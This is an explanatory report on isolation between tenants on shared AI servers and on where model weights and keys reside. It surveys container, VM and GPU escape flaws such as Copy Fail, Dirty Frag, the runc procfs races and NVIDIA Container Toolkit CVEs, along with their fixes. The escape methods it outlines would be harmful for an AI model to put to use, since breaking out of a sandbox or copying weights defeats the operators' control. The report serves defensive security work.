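# Virtual machine, container and GPU escapes on shared AI servers

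## What keeps tenants apart on a shared AI server, and where do the weights sit?

Many organisations run AI models on servers rented from a cloud provider, which can run several customers' programs on one server at once. Each customer is a tenant, and tenants whose programs run on the same physical machine are co-located. The host is that machine and the operating system that runs directly on it. Layers of software and hardware separate each tenant's code from the host and from other tenants. A flaw in one of these layers can allow an escape, in which code inside a tenant's environment gains unauthorised access to the host.

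Providers share servers mostly to save money. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how data centres run language models, describes operators packing as many jobs as they can onto each GPU, the chip that does most of AI's arithmetic. This recovers the cost of the hardware but weakens the isolation between tenants.

An intruder on such a server may find a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who copies the weights can run or adapt the model without paying to train it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that the weights are more exposed once a model goes into service. During training, they keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. For inference,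 which means running the finished model to answer requests, owners copy the fixed weights to many rented machines and leave them in memory for long periods.

### One request, layer by layer

When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot, a serving program such as vLLM receives it and works out which calculations the model needs. The program relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's software interface for GPU computing, to run them on the GPU. CUDA makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the kernel and manages the program's addresses in GPU memory and the movement of data between that memory and the server's own (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*). The GPU does the arithmetic, and the serving program sends back the answer.

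On a rented server, the provider usually runs the program in a container, a virtual machine or both. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The machine, or the code inside it, is called a guest. The table shows the request passing down through each layer when both are used, with the container inside the virtual machine.

| Layer | What it enforces | What control of it gives an intruder |
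|---|---|---|
| Application | Keeps one user's requests apart from another's | Everything the serving program can read, including the weights |
| Container | Limits the files, processes and devices that a group of processes can see | Only the container's own contents; the privileged software is the runtime outside it |
| Guest kernel | Separates programs inside one virtual machine | All memory and devices of that virtual machine |
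| Hypervisor | Gives each virtual machine its own memory and devices | Every virtual machine on the host |
| Host kernel | Separates all programs that run on the host | The whole host |
| GPU driver | Gives each program its own addresses in GPU memory | The kernel that contains the driver, whether the guest's or the host's |
| GPU | Checks memory addresses and, in some modes, holds tenants to separate partitions | The data in GPU memory |

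Providers differ most in where they run the GPU driver. If a virtual machine has its own driver, a tenant who exploits it gains control of the guest kernel, which they may already have. If a container runs directly on the host, the same driver code is part of the host kernel, and a tenant who exploits it can gain control of the server.

### Containers, virtual machines and microVMs

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a machine. A container runtime, which is privileged software on the host, builds that view and starts the processes. Containers start quickly and use little extra memory because they share the machine's kernel with everything else that runs there, so they don't need a second operating system. However, this also means that a tenant's code makes its system calls directly to the kernel that confines it.

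*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running untrusted code, all installed on one physical server. Inside Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, the kernel's version string matched the host's exactly. Until the host is patched, code in the container can therefore exploit a published kernel flaw that any ordinary program can trigger. Under a heavy test load, the Daytona container made 62 different kinds of system call to the host kernel, compared with 13 for the host process that runs a virtual machine under Firecracker, a lightweight system from Amazon.

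The gap exists because a virtual machine has its own kernel, so the tenant's system calls don't reach the host's kernel. The hypervisor is the software beneath that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Linux has one built in, called KVM. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) explains that KVM uses special features of Intel and AMD processors to run guest code directly on the host's CPU. Most guest instructions therefore need no help from host software, but a program on the host has to imitate disks and network cards for the guest. It has to process whatever the guest sends, and every imitated device adds code that may contain a flaw.

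A microVM is a small virtual machine with few imitated devices. Firecracker, built by Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives each microVM a network device, a storage device, a one-button keyboard for resets, and little else. It is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many kinds of memory error. Firecracker provides no GPU, so it is better suited to running code on the CPU, such as programs that AI agents write, than to serving a large model. gVisor instead keeps the container but puts a substitute kernel between it and the real one. The substitute is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls and makes only a limited set of its own to the real kernel.

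A product's isolation depends on its configuration as well as its category. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked how many of 14 kernel features, each with a history of use in escapes or similar attacks, remained reachable from each product. They found 5 for gVisor, 7 for a product built on Firecracker, 11 for Daytona and 12 for Arrakis, which is a microVM product like the Firecracker-based one. One of the 12 came from nested virtualization, a host feature that lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. They assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own server and left attacks between tenants out of scope, so their counts describe the isolation layers and do not rank cloud services.

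Providers often combine the designs, which changes how far a container escape reaches. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that runs code for AI agents, puts each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. It assumes that the code is hostile and already controls the guest kernel. When Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million for breaking its isolation, it excluded container escapes that reach only the guest's operating system, because it treats only the microVM as the security boundary. On a server without the microVM, the same escape would reach the host.

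### Dividing the GPU

A provider can give a tenant a whole GPU or divide one GPU among several tenants. The ways of dividing a GPU differ in how much of the separation between tenants is enforced by hardware.

Under time-slicing, programs take turns on the same GPU. In Kubernetes, which many operators use to place containers on servers, an administrator can present one GPU as several "replicas" and assign them to different jobs. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that these replicas have no memory or fault isolation from each other. As a result, a container that takes more GPU memory than expected can disturb its neighbours, according to the Kubernetes project's documentation. One container still cannot simply read another's data, because each program's work on the GPU has its own address space, as NVIDIA's guide to GPU partitioning, *Concepts*, explains. But that separation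 depends on the shared driver and on address checks in the GPU, and no part of the memory belongs to one tenant alone.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, or MPS, runs up to 48 programs on a GPU at once. It protects each program's memory from the others, but an error in one program can affect the others. NVIDIA designed it for programs that cooperate.

Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, lets an administrator partition one GPU's hardware into as many as seven instances. Each gets its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and internal data paths, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature. On an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the smallest instance has 5 gigabytes and a seventh of the processors. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its Azure Kubernetes service and time-slicing for experiments.

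Two containers on one host that hold separate MIG instances still call the same driver in the host kernel, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out. They also found that on the GH200, which joins an Arm processor to an NVIDIA GPU, all MIG instances share one pool of hardware counters that track memory use, and some information leaks between tenants through these counters.

The provider needs virtual machines to give each tenant a separate driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software divides one GPU among several virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a manager program on the hypervisor and an NVIDIA driver in every guest. Each virtual GPU keeps a fixed block of memory until the administrator removes that virtual GPU. The guests can take turns on the processors, or each can have its own MIG instance. NVIDIA claims strong memory and fault isolation for both arrangements. However, the manager program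 is privileged and serves every guest on the GPU. vGPU also does not support Arm machines, so the strongest option that Nazaraliyev and colleagues could assume for tenants sharing a GH200 was a MIG instance in a container.

In pass-through mode, the hypervisor assigns an entire GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's user guide explains that only the driver in that virtual machine uses the GPU and that the vGPU manager is not involved. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation* compares three allocation types (a full GPU, a MIG instance and pass-through), and only pass-through rules out sharing. The server must still restrict the GPU's access to its memory, because a GPU can read and write that memory without going through the CPU. A hardware unit called the IOMMU does this by translating and checking the addresses that devices use.

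| Mode | How tenants divide the GPU | Driver that the tenant's code calls | Privileged software that tenants share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between containers | By turns | The host's | Host kernel, including the GPU driver |
| MIG instances in containers | By hardware partition | The host's | Host kernel, including the GPU driver |
| vGPU | By turns or by hardware partition, with reserved memory | The guest's own | Hypervisor and vGPU manager |
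| Pass-through | One tenant has all of it | The guest's own | Hypervisor |

### Where the weights and keys are during a job

A well-run service encrypts its stored weights, which are usually in the provider's network storage, and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a key management service decrypts data for approved callers but does not release its master key. An intruder therefore cannot copy the key, but could gain permission to use it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an intruder who took over a model owner's cloud administrator account could grant themselves decryption rights and unlock the stored weights without attacking any server.

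The weights must be decrypted before the GPU can use them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for models of this size. When the service starts, the serving program loads the weights into the host's memory and copies them to the GPU's, where they stay until the service stops. Jain and colleagues note that the GPU reads them for every request and never changes them. Serving software also lays them out in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order. That regularity can be enough for an intruder with a raw copy of GPU memory to reconstruct the model without a record of which block is which.

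Copies of the weights may also remain on the server's local disk, since keeping the downloaded files there lets an operator restart the service faster. In its 2024 study of weight theft, the American research institute RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers bypass a main defence.

Much of this is open to a host administrator by default. Confidential computing hardware encrypts or isolates a workload's memory so that the host should not be able to read it. Among the threats it blocks, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a host administrator reading guest memory, an attacker taking unencrypted weights from disk, and the extraction of keys from a virtual machine's ordinary secret store. Without this protection, all three remain possible. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent in delay and state that most inference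 runs without it. RAND's benchmarks first require it at the fourth of five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups.

| Place | What is there during a job | Can a host administrator reach it without confidential computing? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Decrypted weights, or one GPU's share of them | Yes, through the host's driver or by taking control of the guest that holds the GPU |
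| Host memory, including guests' | Weights while they load; prompts; keys and access tokens in use | Yes |
| Local disk and caches | Weight files, if the operator keeps them there | Yes, unless they are encrypted with a key that the host never holds |
| Secret stores and credential files | Passwords and tokens for storage and key services | Yes |
| Network storage | The complete model, normally encrypted | Only with credentials, which the workload may hold |
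| Key management service | The master key | Not the key itself, but the workload's identity may be enough to request decryption |

An intruder who escapes and gains full control of the host may be able to reach both the contents of its memory and the credentials it holds. The credentials may be worth more. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, far more than one GPU holds, so operators spread the largest models over many GPUs and sometimes over several hosts. An intruder on one of those hosts might find only a fragment of the model in GPU memory, along with a token that opens the complete copy in storage.

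Keeping credentials out of the guest helps against some attacks. Vercel, for example, can add them to outgoing requests on the host side, so they never enter the microVM and hostile code there can't read them. This gives much less protection after an escape, because the intruder is then on the host side, where the credentials are.

### Who the attacker is, and who the victim is

The attacker in an escape starts as a tenant who can run code on the provider's machine. Common ways to get this access are renting capacity like any other customer, uploading a model or container image with hostile code to a service that will run it, and breaking into another customer's account or application. The attacker may have full administrative rights inside a container or guest, but starts with no administrative rights on the host, no physical access to the server and no help from the provider's staff. RAND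 sorts other ways to steal weights into nine categories, including bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers, which even a perfect barrier between tenants would not stop.

A tenant can sometimes cross the barrier without an escape. A side channel lets one program infer another's secrets from timing or other effects of the hardware they share. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip, which can flip bits in physically adjacent rows that it has no right to change.

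All of these attacks can affect anyone on the same server. To reach a chosen victim, an attacker must also get onto the victim's server, and the provider decides where each job runs. The attacker in *Kumo* (2026), a simulator for studying cloud security, cannot see those decisions but can improve the odds by repeating ordinary requests. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tried this on Microsoft's Azure Functions, a service that runs short programs on demand. They used one account as the attacker and another as the victim. In all five trials, the attacker's programs reached at least one machine that was also running the victim's, and they reached 230 machines on average. The whole project on Azure cost less than $25.

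Microsoft did not class the finding as a vulnerability and said it already had defences against side channels. The researchers showed only that the placement step was cheap, and did not read anyone's data. The result may not apply to GPU servers, which run fewer and larger jobs. A tenant who fills every GPU in a server also leaves no room there for another tenant's GPU job.

An attacker who would accept any company's weights can work from whatever host the provider assigns, but one who wants a particular model has to get onto the same host as that model or use the first host to get further into the provider's systems. Customers can avoid sharing a server by paying for single-tenant hosting, which reserves a physical server for one customer, or for a bare-metal server, which runs the customer's operating system without the provider's hypervisor beneath it.

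A CVE is a public identifier for a software flaw, and CVSS is a system that scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on the "attack vector", which is "network" if someone can exploit the flaw remotely and "local" if the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Other things being equal, a local vector lowers the score. That makes sense for an office computer, which an outsider would first have to break into. But a cloud provider sells the ability to run code, so any paying customer meets the "local" condition for a flaw that a guest or container can trigger.

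## How does code get out of an ordinary container?

The host machine's kernel enforces a container's restrictions. Namespaces determine which files, processes and network connections the container can see. Capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions, and a container normally gets only a few. A seccomp filter rejects certain system calls, and a security module such as AppArmor or SELinux adds rules about files, sockets and other kernel objects. The container runtime sets all this up before the tenant's code starts.

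Code can get out by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, which enforces the container's restrictions, or in the runtime, which sets them up. It can also get out without exploiting a flaw if the operator has given the container too much access to the host.

### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

On 29 April 2026, researchers at Xint disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in most Linux kernels released since 2017. It allows local privilege escalation, which means that someone who can already run code on a machine can become root. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* lists a CVSS score of 7.8.

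Copy Fail corrupts the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of file contents in memory to avoid rereading the disk. A process with read-only access to a file can change the cached copy, four bytes at a time. The file on disk stays the same, but every program that reads the file gets the altered version until the kernel drops that version from memory. On an ordinary server, an attacker can become root by altering a program that always runs as root.

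The mistake is in the kernel's encryption code, which ordinary programs can use through a type of socket called AF_ALG. obormot explains in *copy.fail* that a change in 2017 made this code use its output buffer as scratch space, which is safe only if the buffer is disposable. Linux also lets programs pass file data by reference to save copying time, so the kernel can end up using the page cache itself as scratch space. The attack does not depend on timing, and it works the same way on each attempt.

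Namespaces do not divide the page cache, and *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes how this exposes one container to another. The runtime stores each layer of a container image once per machine, even if many images include it, so two containers built on the same Python image read the same cached files. When a container writes to one of those files normally, the file system first makes a private copy for that container. The Copy Fail technique skips the normal write procedure, so the change reaches every container that shares the layer.

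Im demonstrated this between two pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. The pods ran on the same node, which is a physical or virtual machine that runs pods, and their different images shared a Python layer. One pod altered a Python module in memory, and an unrelated payments service in the other pod loaded the altered module.

Another of Im's demonstrations went from a pod to the node on EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service. It altered the cached copy of runc, the program that starts containers, and the node later ran the altered program as root. The resulting command shell's working directory exists on the node but not inside a pod, which is good evidence of a real escape. The node was an Amazon virtual machine, so root there gives control of every pod on the node but not of the physical server underneath.

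An earlier security fix helped make this possible. After a 2019 flaw let containers overwrite runc, runc's developers began making a separate copy of the program each time it ran. They later switched to a read-only view of the original to save memory. This view blocks ordinary writes, but not writes made through a flaw that changes the page cache directly.

obormot describes a different escape on Talos Linux, a stripped-down system for Kubernetes with no command shell and a read-only root file system. A privileged networking pod there regularly runs a program from a layer that a tenant's image may share. Talos's developers documented the problem and released versions with a fixed kernel. obormot concedes that this method fails if the operator builds its system images separately from its tenants' images. Im's escape through runc does not need a layer in common with another pod.

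Copy Fail writes to memory but does not itself reveal any data. To steal weights, an attacker could use it to plant code in a file that the victim's serving program loads. The code would then run with that program's access, including to the weights and any storage tokens. The attacker also has to be on the same node as the victim, which is easy on some shared Kubernetes clusters because a tenant with permission to create pods can also request a particular node.

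### Why Docker's filter did not stop Copy Fail

Docker, the best-known container software, applies a seccomp filter by default. Before May 2026, that filter allowed AF_ALG sockets, and Copy Fail needed no capabilities beyond those of a default container. Docker (2026) describes two attempts to fix this.

Docker version 29.4.2 blocked encryption sockets in its seccomp filter. But Linux has an older system call, socketcall, that can also create them. It passes its arguments through a pointer, which a seccomp filter cannot follow, so the filter cannot distinguish an encryption socket from a network socket. Docker therefore blocked socketcall completely, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs.

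Docker 29.4.3 allowed socketcall again and moved the rule into AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. On a machine where neither is active, code can still make the request through socketcall. Docker recommends a kernel update as the real fix, but its own update did not require a reboot. For several days, Docker's update was also the only protection for users whose Linux distribution had not yet released a patched kernel.

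Tools that scan images or disks for tampering do not detect Copy Fail, since the altered bytes exist only in memory. Im expects tools that check the memory of running programs to work better.

### Dirty Frag: root inside the container, escape inferred

Eight days after Copy Fail, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that also corrupt the page cache. Both are in networking code. When a program sends part of a file over a network, the kernel can put a reference to the cached file in the packet instead of a copy. If the packet goes to the same machine, the receiving code may decrypt it "in place", and so write over the cached file. Kim (2026) traces both flaws to this mistake:

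- **CVE-2026-43284** is in the code for ESP, an encryption protocol that many VPNs use. It lets an attacker write four bytes of their choice. The kernel checks whether the packet is genuine only after the write, so rejecting the packet does not undo the damage. The attacker needs permission to configure the network, which an ordinary user can often get by creating a user namespace, an environment in which they count as root.
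- **CVE-2026-43500** is in the code for RxRPC, which supports a distributed file system called AFS. It writes eight bytes that the attacker can control only indirectly, but it does not require a user namespace.

Canonical's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) gives the two flaws CVSS scores of 8.8 and 7.8 and lists fixed kernels for both. The fix for the ESP flaw marks shared packet data, and the kernel now copies it before decrypting it. Disabling the kernel module used by Copy Fail does not protect against Dirty Frag, which does not use that module.

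The evidence that Dirty Frag allows container escapes is weaker than the evidence for Copy Fail. Canonical said that Dirty Frag "may additionally facilitate container escape scenarios" but that nobody had published a working example. Edera's *Dirty Frag* claims that one compromised pod on a default EKS cluster could give an attacker root on the node, but does not demonstrate it. Edera sells a product that gives each container its own virtual machine.

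*Dirty Frag* (ShivamNayak11) reports a test by another company that sells microVM sandboxes. The public exploit for the ESP flaw gave an unprivileged user root inside a Docker container in under two seconds, with a seccomp filter active. The tester then read system files and some details of the host kernel, but did not report running a command on the host. Gaining root inside a container is a step towards an escape but is not itself an escape.

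It is also unclear how much a default filter would have helped. Docker's documentation says its default filter stops containers from creating namespaces and from using the kernel's store of encryption keys. Kim's exploit for the ESP flaw needs a new namespace, and the one for RxRPC registers a key in that store, so in theory the default filter should block both. ShivamNayak11 says the filter in the test permitted the necessary system calls, which suggests that it was looser than Docker's default. Kubernetes applies a default filter only if it is enabled in the pod's or node's settings, so many pods have none.

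An attacker could probably use Dirty Frag to escape a container on an unpatched machine if the container can reach the faulty code, because the flaws allow changes to the same shared cache that Im used to alter runc. But the published tests went no further than gaining root inside the container.

Other flaws of this type keep appearing. Dirty Pipe corrupted the page cache in a similar way in 2022. Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) followed a few days after Dirty Frag, and *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Solar Designer, 2026) relays Kim's finding that the patch for Dirty Frag had accidentally opened the path that Fragnesia uses. In each case, kernel code writes to memory as if it were private, although the memory also holds a shared copy of a file. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* therefore recommends watching for known flaws and also for suspicious behaviour, such as a web application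 that suddenly creates user namespaces. Watching for new namespaces would miss Copy Fail, which does not need one.

### Races while runc sets up a container

Docker and most Kubernetes systems use runc to start containers. It runs as root and sets up the container's files, some of which come from an image the tenant may have written. If the tenant's code can replace one of these files at the right moment, runc may mount or write to the wrong target. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on whether runc or the tenant's code acts first.

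runc has exposed hosts during setup before. In 2024, researchers disclosed a group of flaws called Leaky Vessels. In the one that affected runc (CVE-2024-21626), the program left a host directory open when it started a container, and the tenant's process could use it to reach the host's files.

In November 2025, the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai announced three more flaws, all of which could lead to a full escape. They involve /proc, a directory of virtual files that programs use to read and change kernel settings. Some of those settings apply to the whole machine, including one that specifies which program the kernel runs when a process crashes. The kernel runs that program outside the container with full privileges, so a container that can change the setting can run its own code on the host. runc normally prevents this by covering sensitive files or making them read-only.

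Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains how each flaw defeats that protection and which defences still work:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc covers a sensitive file with the container's "null" device, which is normally empty. If an attacker has replaced the device with a link, runc mounts the link's target and makes it writable. | User namespaces; running as a non-root user; Docker's default AppArmor profile | SELinux |
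| CVE-2025-52565 | runc makes a similar mistake when it connects the container's console. | User namespaces; running as a non-root user; the default SELinux policy | The default AppArmor profile |
| CVE-2025-52881 | An attacker redirects something that runc itself writes, so that it goes to a different kernel file. This can switch off the container's AppArmor or SELinux rules, or change a setting on the host. | Rootless containers, in which runc has no root privileges on the host | AppArmor and SELinux |

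AppArmor can stop the first flaw and SELinux the second, but an attacker who also exploits CVE-2025-52881 can get past both. User namespaces are a stronger defence against the first two flaws because they map root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host, who has no permission to change the sensitive files.

An attacker can exploit these flaws only by getting the operator to start a container with custom mounts. Sarai says operators who run only trusted images are safe from these attacks. But CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can also request custom mounts. An AI hosting service that builds images from its customers' Dockerfiles may therefore be exposed before it runs any of their models.

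All three flaws have a CVSS score of 7.3. Sarai calculated the scores for runc alone and expects they would be much higher for a networked system such as Kubernetes. The fixes, in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, include more than 20 patches. CVE-2025-52881 is a variant of a 2019 flaw. The developers already knew that attacks like it were possible and were working on a broader fix when other researchers reported that flaw. Sarai's team also found similar flaws in two other runtimes, crun and youki.

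The software that gives runc its instructions can fail in the same way. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) lists five flaws in containerd, which manages images and containers on Kubernetes nodes. The most serious, CVE-2026-50195 (scored 8.8), lets an attacker run code in another pod by tampering with images stored on a shared node. Google Cloud describes another, which lets an attacker add host directories and devices when containerd restores a saved container. It works through CDI, an interface that operators also use to give containers access to GPUs. containerd handles these additions on the host before it starts gVisor, so gVisor's substitute kernel cannot block them. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which also sets up GPU access from the host, has had serious flaws too.

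### When the operator grants too much access

Some of a pod's settings request access to the node, as *Module 4.3* of the training course KubeDojo points out. These settings can let the pod see all of the node's processes or mount one of its directories. They can also run it in "privileged" mode, which removes most of the container's restrictions and makes the node's devices available. If the operator approves such a request, code in the pod does not need to exploit a flaw to reach the node. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, by senyuuri, describes another example, a container that can use the runtime's control socket. Since the runtime has root privileges on the node, anyone who can send it commands can use it to start a new container with full access.

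GPUs give operators more reasons to relax the restrictions. A program in a container can use a GPU only if it has the right device files and driver libraries from the host. An operator who has trouble passing these through might turn on privileged mode instead. The model may then run, but the container can also access the host's disks and every other GPU in the server. An operator might also mount one host directory in several tenants' containers so that they can share downloaded models. Any tenant who can read that directory could copy the weights other tenants store there.

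The operator's own software often needs high privileges too. obormot lists network plugins, storage drivers and monitoring agents that run on every node of many clusters. GPU servers may also run a container that installs the GPU driver, which requires loading code into the host's kernel. Security agents need wide access to monitor everything else. An attacker who takes over one of these programs already has most of the access that an escape would provide. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* says that sandbox developers often turn on privileged mode to build a second layer of isolation inside a container, even though this weakens the first.

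Providers do not always treat excessive access as a flaw. According to CRN's *AWS' EKS Kubernetes 'Critical Security' Flaw Exposes Credentials, Says Trend Micro*, the security company Trend Micro found that containers with too many privileges on EKS could expose AWS credentials. AWS replied that this was "expected behavior" inside the node's trust boundary and that customers were responsible for it. AWS does not plan to change the service, so customers have to fix the settings themselves.

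### Are containers a security boundary?

AWS says in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), its response to the runc flaws, that it does not consider containers a security boundary or use them to separate customers. Google Cloud's bulletin on Fragnesia similarly says that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary". Sarai reports that the developers of LXC, another container system, regard containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure, and so do not treat escapes from such containers as security flaws.

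Defenders of containers can answer that these judgements are too broad, because a carefully configured container is much harder to escape than a default one. A hardened container runs as a non-root user with no unnecessary capabilities, a read-only file system and a system-call filter. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) provides some of the best evidence for this approach. A kernel flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-23111, affected GKE Standard, where customers choose most of the settings. Containers in GKE Autopilot also share a kernel, but its stricter defaults protected them. According to Google Cloud, Autopilot was affected only if a customer turned off the system-call filter or allowed containers to configure the network.

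Other cases also support hardening. CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* showed that the default filter blocked a step needed to escape through an earlier kernel flaw. User namespaces would have stopped attacks through two of the three runc flaws. Hardening also keeps the low overhead of ordinary containers.

The main objection to hardening is that it works only if it blocks something the attacker needs. Copy Fail required no root access, capabilities or new namespace, and the default filter allowed the socket it used. As shayon.dev explains, a filter reduces the number of ways into the kernel, but the system calls it permits still run in the shared kernel.

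A stricter filter could have stopped Copy Fail. Im says that most production programs do not need AF_ALG sockets, so an operator who allowed each program only what it uses would probably have blocked them without knowing about the flaw. Strict filters are harder to rely on when tenants choose their own software and the provider does not know what it needs. A filter must also let a container that serves a model on a GPU call the driver in the host's kernel.

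Hardened containers are therefore a reasonable way to separate one organisation's programs, because an attacker must first take over one of those programs before trying to escape. They are a poor choice as the only barrier between customers who may be hostile, because a hostile customer can already run code on the machine, and a single kernel flaw like Copy Fail can expose every container on it.

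## Why has NVIDIA's Container Toolkit let containers take over the host?

Besides the kernel and runc, containers that use a GPU depend on another piece of privileged software, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. This set of open-source programs provides GPU device files and matching driver libraries when the container starts. On Kubernetes, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs and manages the toolkit. Between September 2024 and July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed four serious flaws in the toolkit. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used two of them to take control of the host.

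### What the toolkit does when a container starts

Wiz traced the process in Docker. Docker sends a description of the new container to NVIDIA's runtime, which adds one or more hooks and passes the description to runc. A hook is a program that runs at a fixed point in a container's life. runc begins to build the container and then calls the hook, which mounts the GPU's device files and libraries so that they also appear in the container's file system. runc then applies the remaining restrictions and starts the tenant's program.

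The hook runs on the host with high privileges, before some of the container's restrictions are in force. It works on a file system that comes from the image, so if a service accepts images from tenants, they choose the files, links and settings that the hook has to handle. A hostile image can take effect before any program in the container starts, so restrictions on that program may come too late.

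Most of what the toolkit mounts comes from the host, where the provider controls it. The exception is CUDA Forward Compatibility, which helps an image built with a newer version of CUDA run on a machine with a slightly older driver. The image carries its own compatibility libraries, and the toolkit makes them available where programs normally look for libraries. A tenant can therefore control both the files that the toolkit mounts and where it mounts them. The first three of the four flaws involve this feature.

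### CVE-2024-0132: checking a path, then using it later

Wiz reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. The toolkit listed the compatibility libraries in the image and worked out where each path led, which should have kept every path inside the container. It then mounted the libraries without checking the paths again, so if a path changed in the meantime, the toolkit could mount something from outside the container. This time-of-check to time-of-use flaw is a race like those in runc, but Wiz could arrange the change through the contents of the image alone.

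Wiz's image made the toolkit mount the host's entire file system inside the container. The mount was read-only, but an attacker could still use it to copy any weight files or credentials on the machine's disk. Linux also lets programs connect to sockets on a read-only mount. Wiz used this to reach Docker's control socket and start a privileged container with full write access to the host.

The attacker needed only to get a crafted image to run on a machine with the toolkit's default configuration. NVIDIA gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*. Wiz found that it could exploit the flaw at several cloud providers, and at some of them it could have compromised a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) reports that Wiz worked on fixes with two AI hosting services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

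gVisor did not prevent the flaw either, although its substitute kernel normally separates a container from the host's kernel. The toolkit does its mounting from the host, so it could still place host files inside the gVisor container. Wiz found that the later step, through Docker's socket, needed changes to work with gVisor on some Linux distributions.

### CVE-2025-23359: the first fix left a gap

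NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2, made the toolkit skip directories and symbolic links (files that redirect to another path) when it mounted libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The fix blocked the method Wiz had used, but an attacker could still change a path between the toolkit's check and the mount.

CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA disclosed in February 2025, is a way around that fix, so NVIDIA had to fix the same weakness twice. Yupeng's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) explains that an attacker could get past the new check using a race condition and shared volumes, which are directories that more than one container can use. Yupeng credits the discovery to Lei Wang, a colleague at the Chinese technology company Huawei. Trend Micro found the same gap while reviewing the patch and describes it in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. Wiz, which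 delayed publishing its technical details because the fix was incomplete, credits NVIDIA's own security team with noticing the problem.

A successful attack again mounts host directories read-only inside the container. Trend Micro describes how an attacker could then gain root through the runtime's socket, but does not report having done so. By April 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded that a proof of concept existed, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). NVIDIA gave the flaw a severity score of 8.3, lower than the original flaw's score, and rated the attack as more complex.

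In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA stopped mounting compatibility libraries from the image by default. Operators can turn the mounting back on, but this also brings back the flaw. For programs that need these libraries, NVIDIA suggested pointing them to the libraries' original location inside the container. This avoids the privileged mount, which was mainly a convenience, but it leaves users with some of the compatibility work because it can cause problems when the same image runs on machines with different driver versions.

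### CVE-2025-23266: settings from the image reached a privileged hook

NVIDIA restored automatic forward compatibility in the next version, 1.17.5, using a new hook. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, Wiz demonstrated an escape through this hook and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz called the flaw NVIDIAScape. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published *NVIDIAScape* two days later.

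The flaw involves environment variables, which are named settings a Linux program receives when it starts. An image can legitimately set them for the tenant's own program. kidbomb's *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* explains how they also reached the hook. Docker copies the image's variables into its description of the container. NVIDIA's runtime added the hook to that description but did not specify which variables the hook should receive, so the hook inherited variables, including the image's, from the process that started it.

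This was dangerous because some environment variables control which libraries a program loads. The hook ran as root on the host, with the container's file system as its working directory. A tenant could therefore make the hook load a library from the image and run the tenant's code with the hook's privileges. The attack required neither a race condition nor memory corruption. In Wiz's demonstration, the code created a file on the host as root.

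The fix in version 1.17.8 explicitly sets the environment for each hook. NVIDIA's release notes describe the change only as a new debugging variable for hooks, so an operator would have needed the security bulletin to understand its purpose. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the new hook.

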